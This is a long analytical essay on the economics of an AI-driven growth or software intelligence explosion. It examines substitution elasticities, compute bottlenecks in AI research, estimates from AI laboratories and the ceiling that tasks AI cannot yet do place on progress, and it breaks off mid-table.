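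An eigenvalue of exactly one is the many-sector counterpart of constant returns to scale in reproducible inputs. At that value, a particular mix of improvements leads to an equal set of further improvements, so growth is exponential. The eigenvalue is 0.73 if AI does 10% of the work and reaches one at about 13%.

Links between sectors matter only if they form a loop. If a 1% improvement in software improved hardware by 5%, but better hardware did nothing for software and neither technology improved itself, the largest eigenvalue would be zero. If a 1% improvement in hardware also improved software by 0.3%, each trip around the loop would multiply an improvement by 1.5, and the largest eigenvalue would be the square root of 1.5, about 1.22. Growth would then explode, although neither link alone could cause this.

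### If tasks are complements

These thresholds assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one. Trammell and Korinek call this the Cobb-Douglas "edge case", and most of the evidence points to a lower value. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They cite a meta-analysis estimate of about 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates are upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond to a change in costs by automating more tasks, which should make the elasticity between capital and labour higher than the elasticity between tasks.

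Computers provide a more direct test. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers have spread to far more tasks. If σ were 1, computers' share of income would stay constant if they did the same tasks and rise as they took on more. According to Jones and Tonetti, that share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. We would expect this fall if computing complements other inputs. The figures come from a 2024 source, so they largely predate the recent surge in spending on AI chips.

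A σ below one could end the explosion quickly. Suppose AI does 20% of people's tasks in every sector and initially contributes 20% of the value of that work. The sum in the explosion condition is then 1.51. If σ is 0.5 and AI takes over no further tasks, AI's contribution falls below the 13% threshold once the number of AI workers has grown by about 60%. After a tenfold increase, AI contributes only 2.4% and the sum falls to 0.18.

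Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks of this kind are important, but they show that fast enough automation of further tasks can offset them.

With σ = 0.5 for research, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result from the explosion paper, which Anton Korinek also co-wrote. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1% because research still depends on physical tasks. This is only partly a test of σ. The model runs only to 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce an explosion. Korinek and colleagues think its effects on innovation are probably a lower bound.

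### Who saves and who invests

The explosion conditions also assume that people invest a constant share of output. The size of that share affects only how soon growth explodes, but a share that kept falling as the economy grew would affect whether growth explodes at all.

With the hardware estimate above, the threshold for all four sectors would rise only from 13% to 14% if investment rose by 0.9% for each 1% rise in output. If spending on chips didn't rise at all, better software and hardware would still produce an explosion at 17%. Saving matters more in the one-sector model, where the feedback depends on turning output into capital.

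Automation could raise or lower the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a shift towards capital income would raise saving. In other models, the same shift lowers saving because retired people own most of the capital and spend it. Higher interest rates could also encourage people to save more, or let them reach the same goal while saving less.

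Trammell and Korinek find that a falling saving rate is unlikely to stop growth from accelerating if machines do all the work and keep improving. The return on investment rises so much that people continue to save some of their income. They would stop only if, as they got richer, they quickly became unwilling to save at any interest rate.

Financing may still be a problem during the transition, because wages help to pay for the machines that replace workers, as Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They describe AI workers as "labour-like in production, but capital-like in accumulation", since AI workers do people's tasks but investors can own them and buy more. Automation reaches what they call breakaway when savings from the income earned by capital and AI workers are enough to pay for further automation.

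Suppose that output is 100, wages are 60 and the next stage of automation costs 15. If workers save 10% of their income and owners save 30%, total saving is 18, which is enough for automation to continue. But owners supply only 12 of that, so automation still relies on workers' savings. If wages fall to 45 while output stays the same, owners save 16.5 and can fund the next stage themselves. Even if output also fell to 98, owners would still save enough, at 15.9. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can become more self-sustaining in this way while making the economy less productive, provided that the extra saving covers any rise in the cost of continuing.

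Having enough savings doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend them on research. Companies innovate because they expect to profit until a competitor comes up with something better. If AI made innovations arrive faster and faster, each would earn profits for a shorter time. In some growth models, this discourages research enough to prevent a growth explosion. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which AI speeds up one stage of innovation but growth falls, because investing in the other stage becomes less worthwhile.

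### Applying human estimates to AI researchers

All three values of r come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r might be higher for AI. Human researchers communicate slowly, whereas extra compute could go into larger, closely integrated systems as well as more systems, which would raise λ. If ideas are getting harder to find partly because nobody can keep enough existing ideas in mind to combine them, larger AI models might also face a lower β.

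The average ability of human researchers may also have fallen as research expanded, so part of the measured decline in returns could come from hiring less able people. AI developers could avoid this by copying their best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that, without this effect, r for the whole economy would be about 0.6 instead of roughly a third, which would lower the threshold in the one-sector model from 64% to 47%.

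However, applying these estimates to a sudden surge in AI researchers requires the extrapolation described earlier, because the research equation puts no limit on parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls unlimited parallel work implausible but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

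Trammell and Korinek explain that if the pace of progress has a ceiling at any given time, whether growth explodes depends on how fast better technology raises that ceiling. Nobody has measured how fast technology raises it.

They also suggest that research may need information that comes only from making and using things. If so, even a large number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate it. The loop would still exist, but output would limit it more than effective compute would.

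### The hardware estimate

The r of 5 for hardware comes from the earlier comparison of chip density with research effort. Trammell and Korinek note that this comparison assumes chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. If advances in optics, chemistry or software also contributed, and research in those fields grew faster than the semiconductor workforce, the true r is lower.

Lower values would raise the thresholds considerably:

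| r for hardware | Threshold for all four sectors | Threshold for hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 22% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |
| 0.32 | 35% | Full automation is not enough |

If σ were one, automating about a third of people's work everywhere would be enough to cause an explosion, even if hardware research were no more productive than research in the rest of the economy. The hardware estimate therefore affects the low figure of 13%, but not the general conclusion that partial automation can cause an explosion.

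The estimate is also based on several decades in which chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors. As they approach physical limits, each further improvement may take much more research than past trends suggest. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, published by Forethought, where Tom Davidson works, puts the chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 65%, compared with about 50% for software alone and about 80% for producing more chips. With an r of 5, full automation of hardware research would exceed the threshold fivefold, so the 65% figure implies substantial doubt that this r would hold for AI researchers.

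## Compute as the scarce input in AI research

The condition for a software intelligence explosion, r above one, assumes that research effort is equal to effective compute, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. This accounts for the AI researchers but not their experiments. Developers test ideas mainly by training models with them, which takes chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could have a million AI researchers but very little compute to test their ideas.

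### Three uses of compute

AI companies use some of their research chips to run AI systems that write code and propose ideas, some to run experiments, and some to train the models they will release. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat these three uses as separate inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The first two help to find better software, and training turns that software into more capable models.

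Experiments seem to use the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Almost no public data shows how much goes into running AIs as researchers, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and similar figures from other companies would help fill the gap.

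Write research effort as

R = F(L, E)

where L is cognitive labour, human or AI, and E is the compute available for experiments. Economists usually give F constant returns to scale. For a factory, that was a claim about the world, which the replication argument supports. Here it is mostly a choice of units, because nobody observes R directly. Suppose that progress is proportional to L^0.3·E^0.3, so doubling both inputs yields only 1.52 times as much. The same expression is (L^0.5·E^0.5)^0.6, which has an F of degree one and a λ of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat constant returns in R as an assumption that costs nothing. This is right if F is homogeneous of some degree. If it has no degree, λ changes with the amount of effort, and estimates from today's laboratories may not apply to much larger ones.

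### Three cases with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI systems do all the cognitive work. A fixed amount of compute, I, runs them, and another fixed amount, E, runs their experiments. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether better software reduces the compute needed for the AI systems, the experiments, or both.

**Only labour gets cheaper.** If doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much thinking but no more experiments, then

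growth rate of A = d·F(A·I, E)^λ·A^(−β)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, is below one, research effort F can only rise towards a ceiling. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. An explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, and they consider this fairly implausible.

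If σ is one, F is (A·I)^(1−w)·E^w, where w is the weight on experiments, and growth is explosive if r·(1−w) exceeds one. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 for compute, growth is explosive only if r is above 3. If σ is greater than one, labour can eventually substitute for scarce experiments, and the threshold returns to r = 1.

**Labour and experiments get cheaper equally.** If better software also lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs rise in proportion to A. Because F has degree one, A factors out:

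F(A·I, A·E) = A·F(I, E)

The growth rate of A is then d·F(I, E)^λ·A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above one, whatever the elasticity of substitution σ, because even inputs that are perfect complements cause no bottleneck when they grow together.

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can improve at different rates, since most experiments involve training models and most AI labour involves running them. If σ is below one, the slower of the two limits progress, so an explosion requires returns above one for both.

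A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If only experiments close to the size of the largest training run are informative, the relevant compute input is E/T, the ratio of experiment compute to the compute in that run. Better software raises E and T by the same factor, so E/T doesn't change, and the ceiling returns when σ is below one. The ceiling also falls if the company moves chips from experiments to bigger training runs. The company could avoid the ceiling for a while by no longer making its best model more capable, so that each full-sized experiment would take less compute as software improved.

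The table shows how the pace of progress changes as software improves. It uses equal weights on labour and experiments, with λ = 1 and r = 1.2, so progress would accelerate in every row if there were no bottleneck.

| What better software makes cheaper | Pace when software is 10 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, σ = 0.5 | 27% of the initial pace | 4% | 0.6% |
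| Labour only, σ = 1 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Labour only, σ = 2 | 64% | 65% | 84% |
| Labour and experiments equally, any σ | 147% | 215% | 316% |

Even when labour is a good substitute for experiments, progress slows at first. With σ = 2, progress regains its initial pace only when software is more than 3,000 times as efficient as it was at the start.

Reality is probably somewhere between the first two cases. Suppose that doubling A multiplies the number of experiments by 2^u and the output of AI researchers by 2^v. In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth is explosive if

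r·(w·u + (1−w)·v) > 1

With w = 0.5, u = 0.5, v = 1 and r = 1.2, the left side is 0.9, just below the threshold. Nobody has measured v, and both exponents should fall as software approaches the limit of what a chip can do. The formula also shows why σ alone can't settle the question. σ describes how much faster research would go this month with more researchers and the same experiments, but better software may let the same chips run more experiments next year.

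### Estimating σ from laboratories' budgets

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimises its costs will then use more compute per researcher, and the size of the change reveals σ:

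ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(wage/price of compute)

For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and the company quadruples its compute per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research in these years, so L is the number of people. Most of their data required some guesswork.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | PitchBook's estimates of headcount | Includes staff who do no research |
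| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models | Uses the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Experimental compute | A third of training compute | Applies one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year |
| Wages | Company accounts where available, otherwise job adverts and salary websites | Partly guesswork |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices, adjusted for chip speed | Nobody outside the companies knows their exact mix of chips |

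The regression has two versions. The first measures experiments by raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, E/T, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

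| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. Using local wages helps address the possibility that a third factor, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, drove up both wages and compute use.

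The two versions give different results because they use different prices for an experiment. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew faster than its price fell. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This suggests that compute is a substitute for labour if the price is measured per unit, since that price fell, and a complement if it is measured per near-frontier experiment, since that price rose.

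Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They note that the raw-compute version has better data. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem. Experimental compute in the data is fixed at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts the same series on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation. The only remaining information about σ is whether headcount moved with prices after allowing for training compute, and 27 observations are too few to learn much about that.

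### What critics of the estimates found

Whitfill and Wu thank readers who commented on an earlier version they posted on a forum. Some of those comments weaken the results considerably.

One reader calculated that, by this method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million in total, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that this kind of error doesn't bias σ if it is unrelated to relative prices, but agreed that it should make people less confident in the estimates.

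Another reader doubted that AI companies minimise costs as the method requires. He guessed that doubling its researchers would help a company like Anthropic about 2.5 times as much as doubling its chips, measured in logarithms, even though it spent only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on chips. In a cost-minimising company with Cobb-Douglas research, these two ratios would be equal, but here they differ by a factor of nine. Whitfill and Wu had a better figure for spending, from a press report that OpenAI paid $700 million in salaries and $1 billion for research compute in 2024. With that spending ratio of 0.7, the two ratios still differ by a factor of 3.6. Whitfill and Wu accepted that the cost of hiring very quickly or bulk discounts on chips could bias their results.

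The most damaging comment on the finding that compute and labour are substitutes was that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If so, the true price of an experiment fell faster than the rental price of chips, and companies responded less strongly to it than the regression implied. Whitfill and Wu agreed and redid the calculation assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, which gave the 0.89 in the last row of the table. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all these checks, but a value below one would make compute and labour complements, although 0.89 is only about one standard error below one.

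However, the assumption that lowers σ to 0.89 also makes σ matter less. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labour, A factors out and r alone determines whether progress accelerates. It may therefore be more important to measure how quickly the compute needed for experiments is falling than to measure σ.

### The case against a compute bottleneck

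Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, Epoch AI supported the bottleneck argument with a σ of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. The strongest reply so far is Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Davidson first calculated how much faster software could progress with unlimited AI researchers and today's chips. The middle column of the table gives his figures, and the other columns show how much those figures depend on the weight of experiments.

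| σ | Maximum speed-up if w = 0.45 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 0.83 | 54 | 32 | 7.4 |
| 0.87 | 205 | 102 | 14 |
| 0.91 | 2,900 | 1,024 | 55 |

Economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson considers a maximum below ten implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He argues that washing-machine factories offer no comparable opportunities. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

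The weight w reflects which input is scarcer today. If a company had all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, more staff would speed up its progress enormously, so w would be tiny and the maximum speed-up very high. AI companies have expanded their compute much faster than their workforces, which might mean that they are short of researchers. If so, the equal weights in the middle column understate the possible speed-up. Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 implies instead that compute is scarcer and that equal weights overstate the speed-up.

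Davidson's other arguments are about σ itself. Most estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies of longer periods also find higher values, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. This reorganisation can take people decades, but AI researchers might do it in weeks. But the extrapolation problem applies to high values of σ as much as to low ones, so it is more a reason for uncertainty than for optimism.

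The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as equally able, so their data can't capture the effect of better researchers.

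He also argues that software progress increases the number of experiments, as in the case where A factors out. He responds to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, since the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have made up for some of the loss.

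AI can improve in several ways, such as through better training data or better tools around an existing model, and a compute bottleneck would have to block all of them to stop an intelligence explosion.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 and that a bottleneck would hardly matter until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But a bottleneck would start to matter somewhat earlier than that. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if it is 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

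### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Data from AI labs could eventually replace some of these arguments. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

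Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the growth in experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55·E^0.45, which also has constant returns to scale. If AI quadruples cognitive labour and nothing else changes, progress is only 2.1 times as fast. For progress to be four times as fast, the company must also quadruple its compute, which it has a strong incentive to do because better researchers make each experiment more valuable. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since a company might have bought less compute if AI had been less useful. But only the labour part of the gain would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

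Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the software feedback is. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, Claude models gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that the newer models made them four times as productive. That is about 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower, because engineers tend to overestimate such gains and because faster coding doesn't speed up experiments. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful, so the latest models may be closer to the 15% threshold.

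### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Limited compute could also slow progress in a way that none of the three cases includes. All three assume that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is wrong for the most important advances.

An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations, including the switch to transformers, made training only about 8 times more efficient. Even after adding other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could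 account for less than a 100-fold gain.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold over the range of sizes they tested. Extrapolating the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Another gain, which also grows with scale, came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Measured in logarithms, these two advances account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. Their estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

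If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was one discovery becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Modern transformers that activate only part of the network for each word (a design called mixture of experts) appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. They show no progress relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage over them.

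This matters for r because past efficiency gains may overstate what research can achieve with fixed compute. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman used an earlier version of these results to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a fixed scale of 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months as compute actually grew. Reducing Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models in the same proportion would give about 1.0, which is the threshold.

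Finding such algorithms may be hard too. If AI researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same, each would have less compute for experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Tillman and Davidson, discusses this problem. A method that makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient is easy to miss, even if it would make a large one 4 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

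Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months against their own recent methods. Suppose a method's benefit rises from 1.1-fold to 4-fold as training compute grows 100,000-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the benefit rises by only about 4% in three months, so growth in compute would bias these measurements only slightly. Companies haven't published the data needed to test this.

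The other reply is that researchers look for methods that suit the compute they have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms for large models because their budgets were growing, and that they would look for different ones if compute stopped growing. Tillman adds that if each scale has its own set of algorithms to discover, past progress is a poor guide to progress at the next scale. An explosion that began with much more compute than companies have today might find more room for improvement than r implies.

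Some evidence from current models suggests that AI progress may not require ever larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shares a chart of the company's models getting better at predicting text over time. He reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. This makes it less likely that useful experiments must keep growing with the largest models, but it doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock was growing the whole time.

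### How quickly the supply can grow

The discussion so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, which is a reasonable approximation for only a few months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it rises by about 80% in six months and nearly 11-fold in two years.

Growth in experimental compute makes a compute bottleneck much less severe. If only labour gets cheaper and σ is below one, research effort can't outgrow experimental compute. When that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, research effort eventually grows at the same rate, and software efficiency grows by a factor of 3.3^r a year. With r = 1, that is 3.3-fold, close to the threefold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent years. The bottleneck would prevent an explosion, but software would keep improving about as fast as it does now.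 If the chip supply grew by only 20% a year, software efficiency would also grow by 20% a year.

For an explosion to happen despite the bottleneck, the supply of chips would have to grow faster and faster, as in the hardware and production loops described earlier.

Besides chips and power stations, data centres need grid connections and permission from local authorities, which can also cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money may eventually run short as well. If spending on AI chips were 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output in a little over four years. Falling prices per operation would let compute grow for longer than spending, but probably not at 3.3-fold a year.

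## Specialised researchers and tasks AI cannot yet do

Expert researchers are another input to AI research that companies can't expand quickly. AI systems can currently do only part of these researchers' work, so progress may come to depend on the few people who can do the rest.

### Why researchers are not interchangeable

The research equation, dA/dt = d·R^λ·A^(1−β), measures research effort with a single number, R. If a leading scientist is a thousand times as productive as a novice, she adds as much to R as a thousand novices, so they can replace her. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

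Dividing research into tasks avoids this conclusion. Suppose a scientist can do every task, novices can do only half of them, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. If the scientist leaves the novices the tasks they can do and concentrates on the others, an unlimited supply of novices raises output to four times what she would produce alone. Without her, they produce no research, however many there are.

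Higher spending also increases the number of experts only slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government increased research spending, a significant part of the increase went into higher pay for scientists, because their number hardly changed. Competition for AI researchers has pushed some offers extremely high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. His claim is weak evidence because Meta is a rival, and high pay doesn't show how much more these researchers contribute, but it does suggest that companies consider them hard to replace.

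Individual companies can still hire quickly. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since late 2022, doubling in under ten months. By Tadepalli's figures, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, doubling in just over three years. The field as a whole can't grow the way a small company can, by hiring from competitors and universities.

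Headcounts may also overstate the growth in research effort, because Ekerdt and Wu (2025) attribute part of the measured decline in research productivity to the lower average ability of new recruits.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli replaces the single measure of effort with the task model used earlier for the whole economy. He defines *capability* as f, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* as the amount of research work one chip does on those tasks.

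Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in units of one human researcher. With ρ = (σ−1)/σ as before, research effort is

R = [f·(X/f)^ρ + (1−f)·(L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This function has constant returns to people and AI labour together, but with a fixed staff and σ below one, R can't exceed

L / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

however much AI labour there is. It can't exceed L + X either. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinly over them, people go back to helping with those tasks, and R equals L + X.

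The table shows research effort for σ = 0.5, as a multiple of what the staff would achieve without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 AI researcher per person | 10 per person | 100 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 10,000 |

Improving efficiency alone moves a company along a row. If AI can do half of the tasks, going from 10 AI researchers per person to 100 adds only about 9% to research effort, because people are already spending all their time on the other half. Progress then slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

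Improving capability alone moves the company down a column. Its chips still do the same total amount of work, so AI that can do more tasks does less of each. With 10 AI researchers per person, research effort can never exceed 11 times its original level, even if AI learns to do almost everything. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because without efficiency gains the number of AI researchers is fixed and progress slows.

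To find the conditions for a software intelligence explosion, let A be efficiency, so that AI labour doubles each time A doubles. Suppose also that each doubling of A divides the share of tasks only people can do, 1−f, by 2^μ. The ceiling set by human labour then rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, whichever grows more slowly, AI labour or this ceiling, determines how fast research effort grows. With chips and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

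r > 1 and r·μ/(1−σ) > 1

where r is λ/β. The first condition is the familiar threshold for software. Tadepalli calls its left side the efficiency returns, the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The left side of the second is the capability returns, the number of times the ceiling doubles.

For example, suppose r is 1.2 and σ is 0.5. If μ is 0.4, the capability returns are 0.96 and progress eventually slows, even though software alone would have passed its threshold. If μ is 0.6, the returns are 1.44 and progress accelerates. Some tasks remain for people at every level of technology, so an explosion doesn't require full automation, but it does require the human share to shrink fast enough.

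In the model, people are still interchangeable. If only a tenth of the staff could do the tasks that AI can't, the ceiling would be a tenth as high but would rise at the same rate. The effect would be worse if the remaining tasks became so specialised that fewer and fewer people could do them. If the number of suitable people fell in proportion to the remaining share of tasks, the capability returns would be multiplied by σ. With σ = 0.5, the 1.44 in the example would drop to 0.72, and progress would slow.

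Quality and quantity are also interchangeable within a task. AI that does a task very well counts the same as AI that does it adequately at low cost. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It seems reasonable for fixing bugs, but much less reasonable for choosing which idea to pursue, because a hundred mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

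### From task lengths to task shares

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the change in f indirectly. He starts with the time horizons that METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

The next step is to assume that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. The automated share is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

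Tadepalli also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a common pattern for quantities with a few very large values. Each doubling of the horizon then removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. He estimates this fraction at 60%, based on how long people took to complete METR's test tasks. If tasks longer than four hours initially made up 74% of the work, as in his sample, an eight-hour horizon would leave humans about 30% of the work and a sixteen-hour horizon about 12%.

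Only part of this progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute. With better algorithms alone, the horizon would double about every nine months, and the share of tasks only people can do would fall by about 69% a year.

The data on long tasks are limited. Of the 96 tasks in his sample, only 15 took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. The fraction removed by each doubling falls from 60% to 30% if he fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, and rises to 73% if he uses data from open-source software developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the company's Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what the existing tasks could measure. METR's update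 from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

A single threshold for task length also describes AI's abilities crudely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If the kind of work matters this much, AI that can handle longer tasks may still leave some short ones for people.

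METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. Tadepalli's result depends only on how fast the human share is shrinking, so the tests could overstate how much AI can do without affecting it. But they would mislead him if AI were also improving more slowly at the messier research.

### Estimates of the two returns

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into an average gain of about 2.5-fold a year. He divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of staff at leading AI companies, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The last column of the table shows the returns each estimate would give by itself.

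| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
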